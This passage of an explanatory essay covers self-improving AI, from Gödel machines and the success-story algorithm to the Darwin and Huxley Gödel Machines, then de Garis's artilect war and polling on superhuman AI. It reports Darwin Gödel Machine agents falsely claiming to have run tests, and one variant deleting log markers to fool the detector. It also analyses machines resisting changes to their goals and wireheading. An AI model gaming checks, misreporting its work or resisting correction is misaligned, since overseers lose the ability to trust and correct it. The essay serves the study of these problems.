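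This approach also avoids the procrastination paradox. Every system in the sequence proves only true statements, so none can prove that somebody will press a button that nobody ever presses. The approach still requires rewards that lose value over time and a world that a computer could simulate, and it does not shorten the proofs.

Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a system that uses probabilities instead of proofs, but according to Fallenstein and Soares, it falls into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and Demski, Hsia and Rapoport built on his observation in *Understanding Trust* (2025).

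They began with an agent that compares expected utilities to choose a complete plan, which specifies a response to everything it might observe. This agent never strictly prefers a plan that includes changing itself. If a robot gains by rewiring its circuits, it can gain as much by pretending to rewire them and then behaving as the rewired robot would. The proof assumes that the agent's payoff depends only on its outward behavior. This assumption would fail if, for example, programs were penalized for being written in C++ instead of Python.

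Demski and colleagues were dissatisfied with this result because no real agent can settle every future decision in one calculation. An agent should be able to trust a later version of itself without predicting what it will do. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares address the same problem for successors far more intelligent than the machine judging them.

Demski and colleagues therefore also studied an agent that makes one decision at a time. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to choose between a red and a green button on two occasions and cannot remember its other choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the chance that it presses green on the other occasion is less than one in three, red is the better bet. It would then have a reason to turn itself into a different kind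 of agent. Demski and colleagues ruled out such cases by assumption, called the assumption "bold and unjustifiable", and sketched a version with other assumptions.

These results help less with recursive self-improvement than they may seem to. The agents in them already pick the option with the highest expected utility, however much calculation that takes, so they would gain nothing from a faster or cleverer program. A real machine rewrites itself because it cannot do all those calculations, and it has to decide whether to trust a successor that can do more of them.

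Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, proved a more general limit. Any automatic check that always finishes and either accepts or rejects a proposed new version of a program must get at least one version wrong, either accepting one that is no improvement or rejecting one that is. This is because somebody can write a version that runs the same check on itself, then does its job badly if the check accepts it and well if the check rejects it. The limit also applies to checks that make random choices, even if they are allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time.

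A Gödel machine deals with this dilemma by rejecting every change it can't prove is an improvement. It therefore misses some real improvements, including versions written to be good only if it rejects them. The Löbian obstacle makes it miss others too, but no design could make it both perfectly reliable and open to every improvement.

### When the axioms are wrong

A proof applies only to the machine and the world that its axioms describe. If radiation flips a bit in the memory that holds the utility function, the goal changes without any proof. Schmidhuber conceded that all physical hardware makes errors. He suggested that the most realistic Gödel machine might be a probabilistic one, for which even the best available statements are true only with some probability.

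Small risks of error add up over many rewrites, even if each rewrite comes with a proof. Engineers can reduce them by storing several copies of the utility function and comparing them, but this does not help if the mistake is in the axioms. A false axiom about the resources a rewrite uses would produce the same wrong conclusion with every copy.

Fallenstein and Soares add that most formal models place the agent outside its environment, where nothing can interfere with its program. A real machine is part of the world, and people or other machines may inspect or alter it. Their own model includes a probability that the boundary between machine and environment breaks down (the 10 percent in the example above). Somebody still has to estimate that probability and predict what would happen next.

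### When the utility function is wrong

In *2006* (2007), an article on the history and future of AI, Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine's goal as an "arbitrary user-defined utility function". The machine therefore protects a bad goal as carefully as a good one. Suppose the cup robot takes cups from people who are still drinking. Its designers offer it a new utility function that forbids this, but with the new function it would wash only 900 cups. The old function scores refusing at 1,000 and accepting at 900, so the robot has a reason to refuse.

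The designers could rewrite the robot's memory from outside without a proof. But if the robot can foresee this, its utility function gives it a reason to stop them. Researchers call a machine corrigible if it does not interfere when people want to change it or shut it down. Demski and colleagues describe this as a further kind of trust, in which the machine leaves the decision to people. The Gödel machine's rule does not provide this trust, because it selects whatever the present utility function scores higher. Designers would have to write corrigibility into the utility function, and there is no accepted formula for it.

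A machine can also drift from what people wanted while its score keeps rising. Moser and colleagues show that an automatic check can be reliable if it judges only a limited number of proposals on a limited test. But they construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the score on that test and lowers the true score. For example, if a camera counts a cup as washed once it looks clean, each new version of a dishwashing robot might rinse a little less, handle more cups and leave more soap behind. The robot would keep its formal goal throughout, much as real systems have done when they cheated on their tests.

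### The machine that presses the lever

Schmidhuber noted that in some environments a machine gets the most reward "by becoming dumb". His example is a task that requires it to repeat the same action forever, as fast as possible, to stimulate its pleasure center. The machine may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. The machine in the earlier lever example deletes its searcher because doing so raises its total from 500,000 units to 999,000, which makes the deletion correct by its own utility function.

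Schmidhuber called such environments "uninteresting", but a machine might turn an interesting environment into one of them. In his standard utility function, reward is a number that arrives as an input. Suppose the cup robot instead gets one unit of reward whenever its camera registers a clean cup, and finds that it can get one unit every cycle by rewiring the camera. Its utility is the sum of the rewards, so rewiring yields much more utility than washing cups, and the proof of this could be short. The robot would then stop washing cups even though its utility function hadn't changed.

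Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through electrodes. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concluded that self-improving machines above a certain capacity will choose it, according to *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), a survey of the field. That claim is too broad, because a robot whose utility function counts actual cups would gain nothing by deceiving its camera. But its designers would have to write axioms that define a clean cup and connect it with what the camera records, which is much harder than adding up rewards.

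A wireheading machine also probably would not become stupid. The lever machine deletes its searcher because, under its axioms, nothing can extend its life. If people could unplug it or it could find another source of power, further thinking would still bring more reward. It would then have a reason to keep its intelligence and use it to guard its power supply, which would make it more dangerous to people than a machine that can only press a lever.

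### What a proof would secure

If a Gödel machine proved a target theorem, its axioms were true, and its hardware worked as they describe, the rewrite would have a higher expected utility than carrying on without it. This comparison uses the utility function in force at the time and includes everything the rewrite would lead to. People could know the rewrite was better by this measure without understanding the new program, because checking a proof takes no insight. A proof would therefore let them judge a change beforehand, provided they understood the axioms and the utility function well enough to know what had been proved. De Garis, by contrast, thought people could only watch what a smarter machine's changes did to them.

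The artilects de Garis expected would not have such proofs. A network evolved by trial and error need not contain any formula for its goal, so there may be nothing for a target theorem to refer to. Someone could write a formula and attach it to the network, but would have to prove that the network acts on it. De Garis's worry about "moral circuits" that change during an experiment therefore still applies to machines built in the way he proposed. It also applies to a Gödel machine whose designers wrote the wrong formula, though there the danger is present from the start.

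His suggestion about survival also remains plausible if there are many machines. Two machines might compete for the same electricity, one making only changes it can prove useful and the other trying changes and keeping whatever works, at some risk to its goal. If the second improves faster and gets more of the electricity, it can make more copies of itself, and the goals that spread will be those that help machines get electricity. This can happen even if no machine has survival as its goal. Schmidhuber expected self-improving machines with different goals to compete for resources. A Gödel machine could keep its goal perfectly and still lose to such rivals. How likely that is depends on how much faster machines can improve by trial than by proof.

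## Self-improvement by proof and by trial: what has been built

In the 1990s, Schmidhuber's group built learning programs that tried out changes to themselves and kept those that led to faster reward. A Gödel machine would change itself only after proving that the change was an improvement, but nobody has yet completed one. The self-improving programs of 2025 and 2026 again test changes by trying them out.

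### The success-story algorithm

*On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (Schmidhuber, 1995) described a learner that improves how it learns, and also how it makes those improvements. Schmidhuber called this "incremental self-improvement". Such improvement is hard to measure because a change to a learning method may help only much later, through other changes it makes possible.

Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, tested a way of measuring it. Their learner has a single life, and its clock never restarts. Before each change, it saves whatever it would need to restore its old version. At certain checkpoints, it works out how fast reward has come in since each change that is still in place. Write R(t) for the total reward up to time t, and t₁ to tₖ for the times of those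 changes, oldest first. The success-story algorithm undoes changes, starting with the newest, until the rest satisfy this condition:

R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(t₁)]/(t − t₁) < … < [R(t) − R(tₖ)]/(t − tₖ)

The learner must have gained reward faster since its oldest surviving change than over its whole life, faster still since the next surviving change, and so on.

Suppose a learner makes change A at time 100, when it has earned 10 units of reward, and change B at time 200, when it has earned 30. At time 300 it has earned 45. It has averaged 0.15 units per step over its whole life, 0.175 since A, and 0.15 since B. The learner undoes B because reward has come in more slowly since B than since A. It keeps A because reward has come in faster since A than over its whole life.

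The algorithm credits a change with everything that happens after it, including the effects of later changes, so it rewards changes that prepare the way for others. It also counts the time the learner spends learning, so a slow learning method has to improve results enough to make up for the time it uses.

But the learner has only one history to go by. If it earns nothing between time 300 and time 500, its average since A falls to 0.0875, below its lifetime average of 0.09, so it undoes A as well. The reward might have dropped because of a harder task that has nothing to do with A. Schmidhuber and his colleagues accepted this weakness and noted that the algorithm makes little sense in a world where reward keeps falling whatever the learner does.

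### What the learners achieved

In one experiment, a simulated agent had to find its way to several goals in a maze of 23 by 23 squares. It could sense only whether the way ahead was blocked and whether there was an opening to its left or right. It used a version of Levin's search to look for short programs that would lead it to each goal. Whenever a program worked, its instructions became more likely in later searches.

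Plain Levin search, which learns nothing from earlier goals, took 27.8 million steps to find all seven goals once. The adaptive search went through forty rounds, starting with four goals and adding another after every ten rounds. All forty rounds took 1.82 million steps without the success-story algorithm and 873,000 with it, each at its best learning rate. Without the algorithm, the agent missed some goals at many learning rates, but with it the agent found every goal at every rate tested.

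The improvement came from undoing changes that had gone too far. After the agent reached the fifth goal, its search strongly favored the simplest program for that goal, which made the sixth harder to find. Time passed without enough new reward, so the algorithm undid some of the changes, and the agent found the sixth goal sooner. At the end of the run, 63 changes were still in place, compared with 996 without the algorithm.

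Another experiment came closer to recursive self-improvement. One of the learner's instructions could raise the probability of any instruction in its program, including that instruction itself, so the learner could change how it learned. Its task was to compute a series of formulas, from x + y to (x + y − z)⁸.

The researchers estimated that random search would need about 10¹⁷ attempts to find a program for the last formula, while the learner needed about 10⁸. Its final program subtracts y from z, subtracts the result from x, and then squares the answer three times. The learner had modified itself about 500,000 times, but only about 200 of those changes were still in place.

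The speedup by a factor of a billion overstates the benefit of self-modification. The researchers had arranged the formulas in order of difficulty, which random search could not exploit, and they did not report how an ordinary learner would have done with the same series. They also found it difficult to tell how much the learner had improved at modifying itself. Their best evidence was that it made self-modifying instructions much more frequent early in its life and much rarer near the end, when little was left to learn.

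The same method worked on a task in which two agents had to find keys and open doors for each other to reach a goal. Over 130,000 trials, the average trial became 60 times shorter.

The design also let a learner postpone its next checkpoint, using an instruction that made the checkpoint wait until a certain number of rewards had arrived. This is useful because nobody knows in advance how long a change will take to improve results. However, as Schmidhuber and his colleagues noted, it also lets the learner delay the evaluation of bad changes. In the experiment with the formulas, they set the interval themselves, at five rewards.

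### Attempts to build a Gödel machine

In 2006, three years after publishing the design, Schmidhuber wrote that practical implementations did "not yet exist". He thought they would probably need a careful choice of initial axioms and proof searcher. Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in his group at IDSIA, then tried to build one.

In *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011), Steunebrink and Schmidhuber began by revising the mathematics, because the original formulas were hard to turn into code. The old utility function sums rewards over numbered time steps, but a program consists of instructions, and it is not obvious which one will be running at step 7,000,000. The old target theorem compares setting a bit to 1 with setting it to 0, but leaves out the program that the bit would start.

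They solved both problems with a continuation, an idea from programming languages. A continuation describes what a program will do next. For a dishwashing robot, it might be "check the battery, then recharge if it is low and wash a cup if it isn't". The robot cannot know which branch it will take until it has checked, so it averages over both. If the battery is low one time in ten, and washing a cup earns one unit of reward while nothing else earns any, this continuation has an expected reward of 0.9 units.

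The new utility function works through a continuation c one instruction at a time, starting from a state s of the machine:

u(s, c) = expected reward in s + expected value of u(s′, c′)

Here s′ and c′ are the state and the continuation after the next instruction. The function calls itself until no instructions are left, so it needs no separate symbol for the end of the machine's life. As in the original design, the machine judges every future state by its present utility function. But it takes its beliefs about the world from the future state, since it may have learned something by then.

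The new target theorem names the candidate program, *switchprog*, directly:

u(s, {wait until t, then run *switchprog*}) > u(s, {carry on as before})

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber described two ways for a machine to establish that a change to itself would be an improvement. It can derive theorems from axioms and check whether one of them has the right form, as in the original design. Or it can start with a candidate change, copy its own state into a protected area, and run itself there with and without the change until it is clear which is better or time runs out.

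The second way only works if the machine can take shortcuts. "Carry on as before" includes all the searching the machine would do for as long as it runs, and simulating that step by step on the same computer would take at least as long as doing it. The machine would still need general reasoning about what its search is likely to find, and the Löbian obstacle applies to that reasoning.

By 2011 they had built a virtual machine, a program that imitates a computer. It ran a programming language in which code can inspect and change itself. They planned to write the whole Gödel machine in this language and described the full version as an "ongoing effort". They also argued that building one was less difficult than it might seem.

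They added that attaching a proof searcher to an existing program is always harmless, because if the searcher takes half of the computing time, the owner can compensate by buying a computer that is twice as fast. But, as in the lever example, the original program would get twice as much done on that computer without the searcher.

Two years later, Steunebrink described the work in MIRI's interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013). The virtual machine, now called Sleight, let a running program read and change its own code, its variables, and the record of which routines it was running. Sleight divided the program's work into such small steps that, on an ordinary desktop computer, there were about 50 million opportunities a second to pause and inspect the program. A program could easily cripple itself, but it could not crash Sleight. Steunebrink considered this part of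 the problem solved.

He did not have a working proof searcher. He was still encoding the rules by which Sleight runs programs, so that a program running on Sleight could reason about those rules. He named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. He also did not know how well existing theorem provers would work. They normally assume that what they reason about does not change, but a Gödel machine's prover has to reason about a running program that contains the prover itself and has limited time and memory.

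Steunebrink had built a machine that could change any part of itself at any moment, but he had not built the part that would identify which changes were worth making. He was "not too optimistic" that someone could write an ultimate algorithm, start it, and wait. He expected that people would have to spend a lot of time testing and correcting such systems, as they would a child. He was also working on a second project that took this approach.

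### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a paper on AI systems that design algorithms, dates the first feasible implementations to the arrival of agents based on large language models. But these implementations leave out the proof. In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), Zhang and colleagues kept the idea of a program that rewrites its own code but replaced the proof with tests.

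The program is a coding agent, made up of a language model and ordinary code that lets the model read files, run commands and edit text. Rewriting the agent means editing this code, for example to give the model a better editing tool. The language model stays the same. Improving the code is a coding task, so a better coding agent should also be better at improving itself.

The system starts with one simple agent and repeats these steps:

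1. It chooses one or more agents from an archive as parents.
2. Each parent edits a copy of its own code, which produces a new agent.
3. The new agents work on a set of programming tasks, and the system scores them.
4. Agents that still work go into the archive with their scores. The system discards the rest.

The archive keeps mediocre agents because better ones may descend from them. Suppose an agent rewrites its editing tool and at first solves fewer tasks because it does not yet use the new tool well. A system that kept only the best agent would discard it. With an archive, it can become a parent later, and a descendant that learns to use the tool may outperform all the others.

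The first agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in 2024, and had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It solved 20 percent of a set of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from public software projects. The best descendant solved 50 percent. On Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

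The best score would rise somewhat even if no variant were better than the first. If 80 agents each attempt 200 tasks, with a 20 percent chance of solving each one, the luckiest will probably score about 27 percent. A rise to 50 percent is much too large for luck alone, but an agent chosen for its high test score will probably do somewhat worse on new tasks.

The researchers also ran two versions of the system with parts removed, and both ended with lower scores than the full system. In one, the first agent made all the edits, so later agents could not use their better coding skills to improve their successors. The other had no archive, and each agent descended from the latest one.

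The version with a single editor matters most for recursive self-improvement, because its lower score suggests that getting better at coding helped the agents improve further. But as *Hyperagents* (2026) points out, people wrote the step that turns an agent's failures into an instruction for the next edit. The agents could get better at carrying out that instruction, but they could not change that step, the archive, or the rule for choosing parents.

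Zhang and colleagues also reported a case of cheating. Some agents claimed in their logs to have run a tool, such as a set of tests, when they had not. The researchers asked the system to reduce these false claims, which they detected using markers in the logs. One variant got a perfect score by removing the markers, so the detector found nothing. The researchers caught this because the change was in code they could read. A change inside a neural network would have been much harder to spot.

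### Judging a variant by its descendants

An agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. An agent might solve many tasks with code so tangled that every further edit breaks something. In 2025, Wang and colleagues at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, where Schmidhuber also works, presented the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which tries to measure directly whether an agent will have good descendants.

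The name refers to the biologist Julian Huxley and his term "clade", which means an ancestor together with all its descendants. As *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains, the system judges an agent by combining the test results of its whole clade. Here is an invented example, in which each agent attempts 100 tasks:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the agent solves | 50 | 40 |
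| Tasks its first child solves | 40 | 52 |
| Tasks its second child solves | 38 | 55 |
| Success rate of the clade | 128 of 300, or 43 percent | 147 of 300, or 49 percent |

Agent A scores higher than agent B, but A's children are worse than A, while B's children are better than B. B is therefore the more promising parent for further descendants.

A success rate based on only a few tests is unreliable, so the system treats each clade's true rate as uncertain. It chooses the next parent by Thompson sampling, which draws a random value for each clade from the range that its results make plausible and picks the agent with the highest draw. For agent B, the draw will nearly always fall between 43 and 55 percent. For a new agent that has solved three tasks out of five, it could easily be 40 or 75 percent. A new agent therefore has some chance of being chosen, but that chance soon shrinks if it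 does badly.

Wang and colleagues reported that their system produced better coding agents than the Darwin Gödel Machine and used less computing time. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of every clade could do what Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine does. This is because a clade's value takes into account all the later changes an edit leads to, as a target theorem must.

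No real system can compute that value exactly, because most of the descendants do not exist yet. The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it from the few descendants it has built and tested, so the theorem does not guarantee that any particular edit is useful. The estimate has more in common with the success-story algorithm, which also evaluated a change by what happened after later changes had built on it. The main difference is that the 1990s learner learned in a single continuous run and had to undo a bad change, while the newer system can go back to any agent in its archive.

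### Other systems and what people still decide

Several other programs modify themselves in similar ways. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Gödel Agent, which replaces parts of its own code in memory while running, and Live-SWE-Agent, which makes itself new tools while working on a software problem. In SICA, the best agent so far edits the entire code that all later agents will use. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (August 2026) presents another system that evolves coding agents.

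*Hyperagents* lets agents change more of their own code than the Darwin Gödel Machine does. It puts the code that solves tasks and the code that proposes improvements into one program, and the agent can edit both. An agent could, for example, rewrite the procedure that decides which of its failures to work on next. This also makes the method usable outside programming. Getting better at judging essays does not make an agent better at editing code, so it needs another way to improve its improvement procedure.

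None of these systems has to prove that a change is useful. They differ mainly in how much of themselves they can change:

| System | What it can change | What decides the fate of a change | What people supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success-story learner | The probabilities of its instructions, including those that change probabilities | Whether reward speeds up afterward | Instructions, tasks and rewards |
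| Gödel machine (design only) | Nearly all of its software | A proof that the change raises expected utility | First program, axioms and utility function |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The code around the language model | Test results of the new agent | Language model, tests, archive rules and the step that proposes edits |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The code around the language model | Test results of the agent and its descendants | Language model, tests and selection rule |
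| *Hyperagents* | The code around the language model, including the step that proposes edits | Test results of the new agent | Language model and tests |

The language model appears in the last column for all three recent systems, and this limits how much they can improve. Suppose a given model could solve at most 70 percent of a set of tasks, however good the code around it. An agent that started at 20 percent might improve quickly at first, but its gains would shrink as it approached 70. Going higher would require a better model, and these systems do not train one. Their results are therefore weak evidence for Good's intelligence explosion.

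### Closer to selection than to proof

The programs that have worked so far resemble de Garis's method more than the Gödel machine. They produce variants, test them, and build on those that do well. De Garis expected that people would have to work this way because nobody could calculate in advance what a complicated change would do. Steunebrink's experience supports this view, since the proof searcher was the part he could not finish. Schmidhuber had also tested self-modifications by trial for years before he designed a machine that would prove them useful, so the record does not simply count against him.

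De Garis's genetic algorithm made random changes, whereas the language models in the recent systems can read the record of a failure and suggest an edit that might fix it. They can do this because they have learned from a huge amount of code that people wrote. Each attempt is therefore far more likely to succeed, so a system can make progress with dozens of variants, where evolving a network takes thousands.

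The edits are also easier to understand than de Garis expected evolved machines to be. People can read the code a coding agent adds to itself, although they cannot read the language model that wrote it. As long as agents change only their code, researchers can inspect each change before using it. They would lose most of this advantage if agents began to retrain their own models.

De Garis also asked how a machine could judge changes to its own highest structures. In these systems it doesn't have to, because people, not the agents, choose the tests. But that is not enough, because the variant that removed the markers could still change the evidence by which the researchers measured their goal, even though it could not change the goal itself. A Gödel machine with a well-written utility function would have rejected that edit, since hiding false claims does not reduce their number.

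Proof could still be useful for the narrower job of showing that an edit leaves certain files untouched. This is much easier than proving that an edit will make an agent a better programmer, which would require a theory of which edits help a language model, and nobody has one. A system could test whether its changes are useful and separately require a proof that they do not affect the logs, the tests or the scoring code.

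## Would people go to war over building superhuman machines?

The self-improving programs of 2026 are a long way from artilects, but de Garis thought people would begin killing one another well before artilects existed, once they could see that such machines were coming.

### From household robots to war

In his 2008 paper, de Garis described a chain of events that starts with useful household robots. The robots become smarter every year, and people notice them catching up with humans. Alarm grows, and political parties form around the Cosmist, Terran and Cyborg positions. Then people start assassinating the heads of companies that build artificial brains and setting fire to robot factories. The Terrans seize power in a coup against the world government that he thought would probably exist by then, and begin killing Cosmists and Cyborgs by the million. But the Cosmists, who expected this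 and armed themselves, strike back, and billions of people die.

In the 2001 draft of his book, de Garis imagined a longer path to war. An accident, such as a household robot poisoning its owners' drinks, turns the public against smart machines. The United Nations tries to ban machines above a safe level of intelligence. A country such as Japan, whose prosperity might depend on robots, may refuse the ban if its competitors do, and Terran countries respond with an embargo. After more accidents, nearly every government accepts the ban. A few hundred Cosmists then move to the asteroid belt, where they pose as miners or as a religious order while they develop artilects and weapons. When the Terrans discover the colony and threaten to destroy it, the Cosmists threaten Earth in return. If the Terrans win the war that follows, new Cosmists try again a few decades later.

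De Garis admitted that much of this was speculation. He said the details didn't matter much, because many conceivable scenarios would end in gigadeath. But a long chain of events is less likely than any of its steps. If each of six steps had an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, all six would happen only about 26 percent of the time. Several possible routes would raise the total probability, but both of his depend on the same step, one side attacking because it fears what the other will be able to do later.

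### The reason to strike first

Many disputes have involved alarm, angry new parties and even assassinations without leading to a world war. De Garis argues that this one is different because the Terrans have only a limited time to win. Artilects and advanced Cyborgs would easily defeat ordinary people, so Terrans who wait to find out whether the machines are hostile may find out too late. The Cosmists can follow the same reasoning and prepare for an attack.

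A preventive war is one that a side starts to stop the other from becoming stronger. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the American political scientist James Fearon (1995), explains how such wars can happen. War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. They may still fail to reach it, because the side that is growing stronger cannot commit to keeping the bargain later.

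Suppose Terrans and Cosmists each value full control over the future of AI at 100 points, and each would lose 20 points in a war. The Terrans have a 70 percent chance of winning now, so fighting is worth 70 − 20 = 50 points to them and 30 − 20 = 10 to the Cosmists. Both would prefer a treaty that gives the Terrans 60 points and the Cosmists 40. But in ten years, the Cosmists will have better machines and an 80 percent chance of winning. A war will then be worth 80 − 20 = 60 points to them, so they will refuse any deal that gives them less, leaving the Terrans at most 40. If both sides care only about the final outcome, the Terrans do better by attacking now.

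De Garis therefore identified a real cause of war. Many historians think that fear of Russia's growing strength helped persuade German leaders to risk war in 1914. But governments have also chosen not to attack rivals who were growing stronger. The United States had atomic bombs four years before the Soviet Union but did not use them to stop the Soviet program. In the 1960s, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites and decided against it.

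The example also suggests how people could avoid the war. The Terrans attack only because the Cosmists will be stronger later, so they would have no reason to attack if a treaty reliably kept the Cosmists from gaining strength. De Garis doubted that governments could enforce such a treaty. He imagined people building artilects in their basements with molecular technology, and feared that democracies would have to become more like police states to catch them. So far, however, companies train the most capable AI systems in huge data centers, which are hard to hide. This makes his objection much weaker than it would be if people could build such systems in basements.

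De Garis also described a binary choice between building artilects and not building them. Fearon considered whether wars happen because two sides cannot divide what they are fighting over, but gave this explanation less weight than the others he considered. AI can be more or less capable, so the two sides could bargain over how capable it may become and who may use it. The UN ban in de Garis's own scenario is such a compromise, because it sets a limit but still allows useful robots.

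Fearon's argument is about states, which have armies and can decide to use them, whereas Terrans and Cosmists would live in the same cities, and sometimes in the same families. To launch a first strike, the Terrans would have to take over one or more governments. But a movement that controlled those governments could ban artilects and arrest people who broke the law, which would be far less dangerous to its own supporters than a war.

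### How many people would die

De Garis got his figure of billions from a graph of deaths in major wars. It shows 1 million for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War, 50 to 100 million for the Second and "billions" for the artilect war. He also cited total political deaths in the 20th century, but gave the figure as about 200 million in an essay, de Garis (2001), *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, and about 300 million in 2008.

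De Garis did not publish a calculation, but one is easy to reconstruct. If a major war killed 1 million people in 1815 and 75 million in 1945, the number grew by about 3.4 percent a year. At that rate, a major war in 2090 would kill about 9 billion. The result depends heavily on the starting figure. Some historians estimate that the Napoleonic Wars killed about 5 million people or more, which gives a much lower figure for 2090. De Garis also left out the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in China that ended in 1864 and killed at least 20 million people.

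| Starting point | Yearly growth up to 75 million deaths in 1945 | Deaths in a major war in 2090 |
|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars, 1 million deaths by 1815 | 3.4 percent | About 9 billion |
| Napoleonic Wars, 5 million deaths by 1815 | 2.1 percent | About 1.5 billion |
| Taiping Rebellion, 20 million deaths by 1864 | 1.6 percent | About 800 million |

The line from de Garis's own starting point reaches about 13 billion deaths by 2100, which is impossible if the world has only about 10 billion people by then, as the United Nations expects.

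Wars also do not seem to follow a line of this kind. Aaron Clauset, an American computer scientist, studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018). He found the record consistent with a process that has no trend, in which wars start at a steady average rate and a few are enormous. The relative peace since 1945 would have to last another century or more before it counted as good statistical evidence of a decline in war. By the same reasoning, two world wars within 30 years do not show that wars keep getting bigger. Clauset's model allows for a war with a billion battle deaths, but the typical wait for one is over a thousand years.

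Bear Braumoeller, an American political scientist, also found no general decline in the deadliness of war. In *Only the Dead* (2019), he warned that a war, once started, can still grow to a terrible size. His work contradicts the view that war is dying out, but it doesn't support de Garis's rising curve either.

Studies of past wars cannot rule out a new cause of war or a new weapon, but a better reason to take de Garis's gigadeath seriously is that existing weapons could cause it. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global Food Insecurity and Famine*, estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, most of them through hunger after smoke blocked the sunlight that crops need. It is more doubtful that a dispute over AI would start such a war.

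### The votes at his lectures

After his talks, de Garis asked his audiences whether humanity should build artilects even though they might decide to wipe it out. He had expected about 10 percent to vote for building them, but usually 40 to 60 percent did. He found this discouraging because he thought an even split would make the conflict more bitter.

These votes are weak evidence of what the public thinks. People who go to a lecture on godlike machines are probably more interested in them than most people are, and they had just heard a speaker who found artilects awe-inspiring. De Garis did not report how many people voted or abstained. The votes also had no consequences, and hardly anyone voting at a lecture is deciding whether to kill for their opinion. Someone could vote yes out of curiosity and still want the government to stop a company that tried to build artilects.

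De Garis himself didn't fully trust the even split. In 2001 he guessed that most people would side with the Terrans once the danger felt real, because fear is so powerful. The two sides would then no longer be similar in size. He could reply that even a small minority of Cosmists could build terrible weapons, because it would include some of the world's richest and most brilliant people. But then we could learn little about the war from the votes, because its course would depend on what that minority could do.

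### Three critics

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, took the optimistic side when he discussed the subject with de Garis in the BBC program *Human V2.0*. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that people would merge with their technology. If nearly everyone adds machinery to their body gradually, humanity may never split into camps. People already accept pacemakers and hearing implants without thinking of those who have them as a different species.

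De Garis, who expected many people to refuse such changes, thought Cyborgs would make the conflict worse. In 2008 he wrote that their growing number in daily life would bring the Terrans' first strike closer. Fearon's argument helps explain why. Each new Cyborg would make the other side stronger, and because the implants could be tiny, the Terrans would not know how strong it had become. A treaty is also harder to enforce when inspectors have to look inside people's heads. In his 2001 draft, de Garis imagined Terrans scanning the brains of people who wanted to leave Earth. But this reply works only if the implants make people much more powerful, since an implant that restores hearing, for example, gives nobody a reason to strike first.

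Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher who edited a journal issue on artificial brains with de Garis, has long expected human-level AI much sooner than de Garis did. If Goertzel is right, the machines could arrive before the Terrans have organized politically or militarily. De Garis accepted in 2001 that machines might improve themselves so fast that the debate became irrelevant. He thought this was probably more than a generation away, because scientists would have to work out the brain piece by piece. In the meantime, he expected "partial disasters" and thought people would have time to choose sides.

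That timetable is less convincing now. Developers built today's language models without first discovering how the brain works, so progress in AI need not wait for neuroscience. A war between mass movements needs decades of visible but incomplete progress, and AI may not develop that slowly.

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the American religion scholar Robert Geraci argued that popular books on robotics and AI, including de Garis's, repeat a pattern from Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world, in which a flawed world gives way to a perfect one. The artilect war fits this pattern well, since it has two irreconcilable camps, a final battle and the arrival of godlike beings. The resemblance is a reason to ask whether de Garis was following the evidence or a familiar story, but it can't show that he was wrong. De Garis agreed with part of the comparison, since he presented Cosmism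 as a religion for scientists.

### What people say they want

Pollsters have since put a similar question to far more representative groups. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025 for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all mental tasks and can improve themselves and design even better AI. The description mentioned both the enormous benefits supporters expect and the extreme risks critics fear.

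Of those surveyed, 64 percent opposed developing superhuman AI under present conditions, including 30 percent who thought nobody should ever develop it. The other 34 percent would allow it once developers had confirmed it was safe and controllable. Another 16 percent supported continued development, and 16 percent were in between. De Garis's question had no option for people who wanted to wait until the machines were safe, so some of these people may have voted yes and others no.

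The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which presents the same poll, adds that only 5 percent wanted development to proceed as quickly as possible. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so it has an interest in such results. Respondents were also told that superhuman AI might follow human-level AI within months or weeks, which could have alarmed some of them.

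De Garis was right that many people feel torn. In the same survey, 66 percent considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, but 56 percent considered space exploration and colonization a good reason to develop it. At least 22 percent must therefore have accepted both the main Terran reason and one important to the Cosmists. Expanding human capabilities and consciousness, a Cyborg motive, was a good reason to develop it according to 53 percent.

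The closest thing to a Cosmist camp was the 52 percent of people working in AI who supported unrestricted development. But respondents could support more than one approach, and the approach AI workers supported most was slow, heavily regulated development. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of two camps that would rather fight than compromise.

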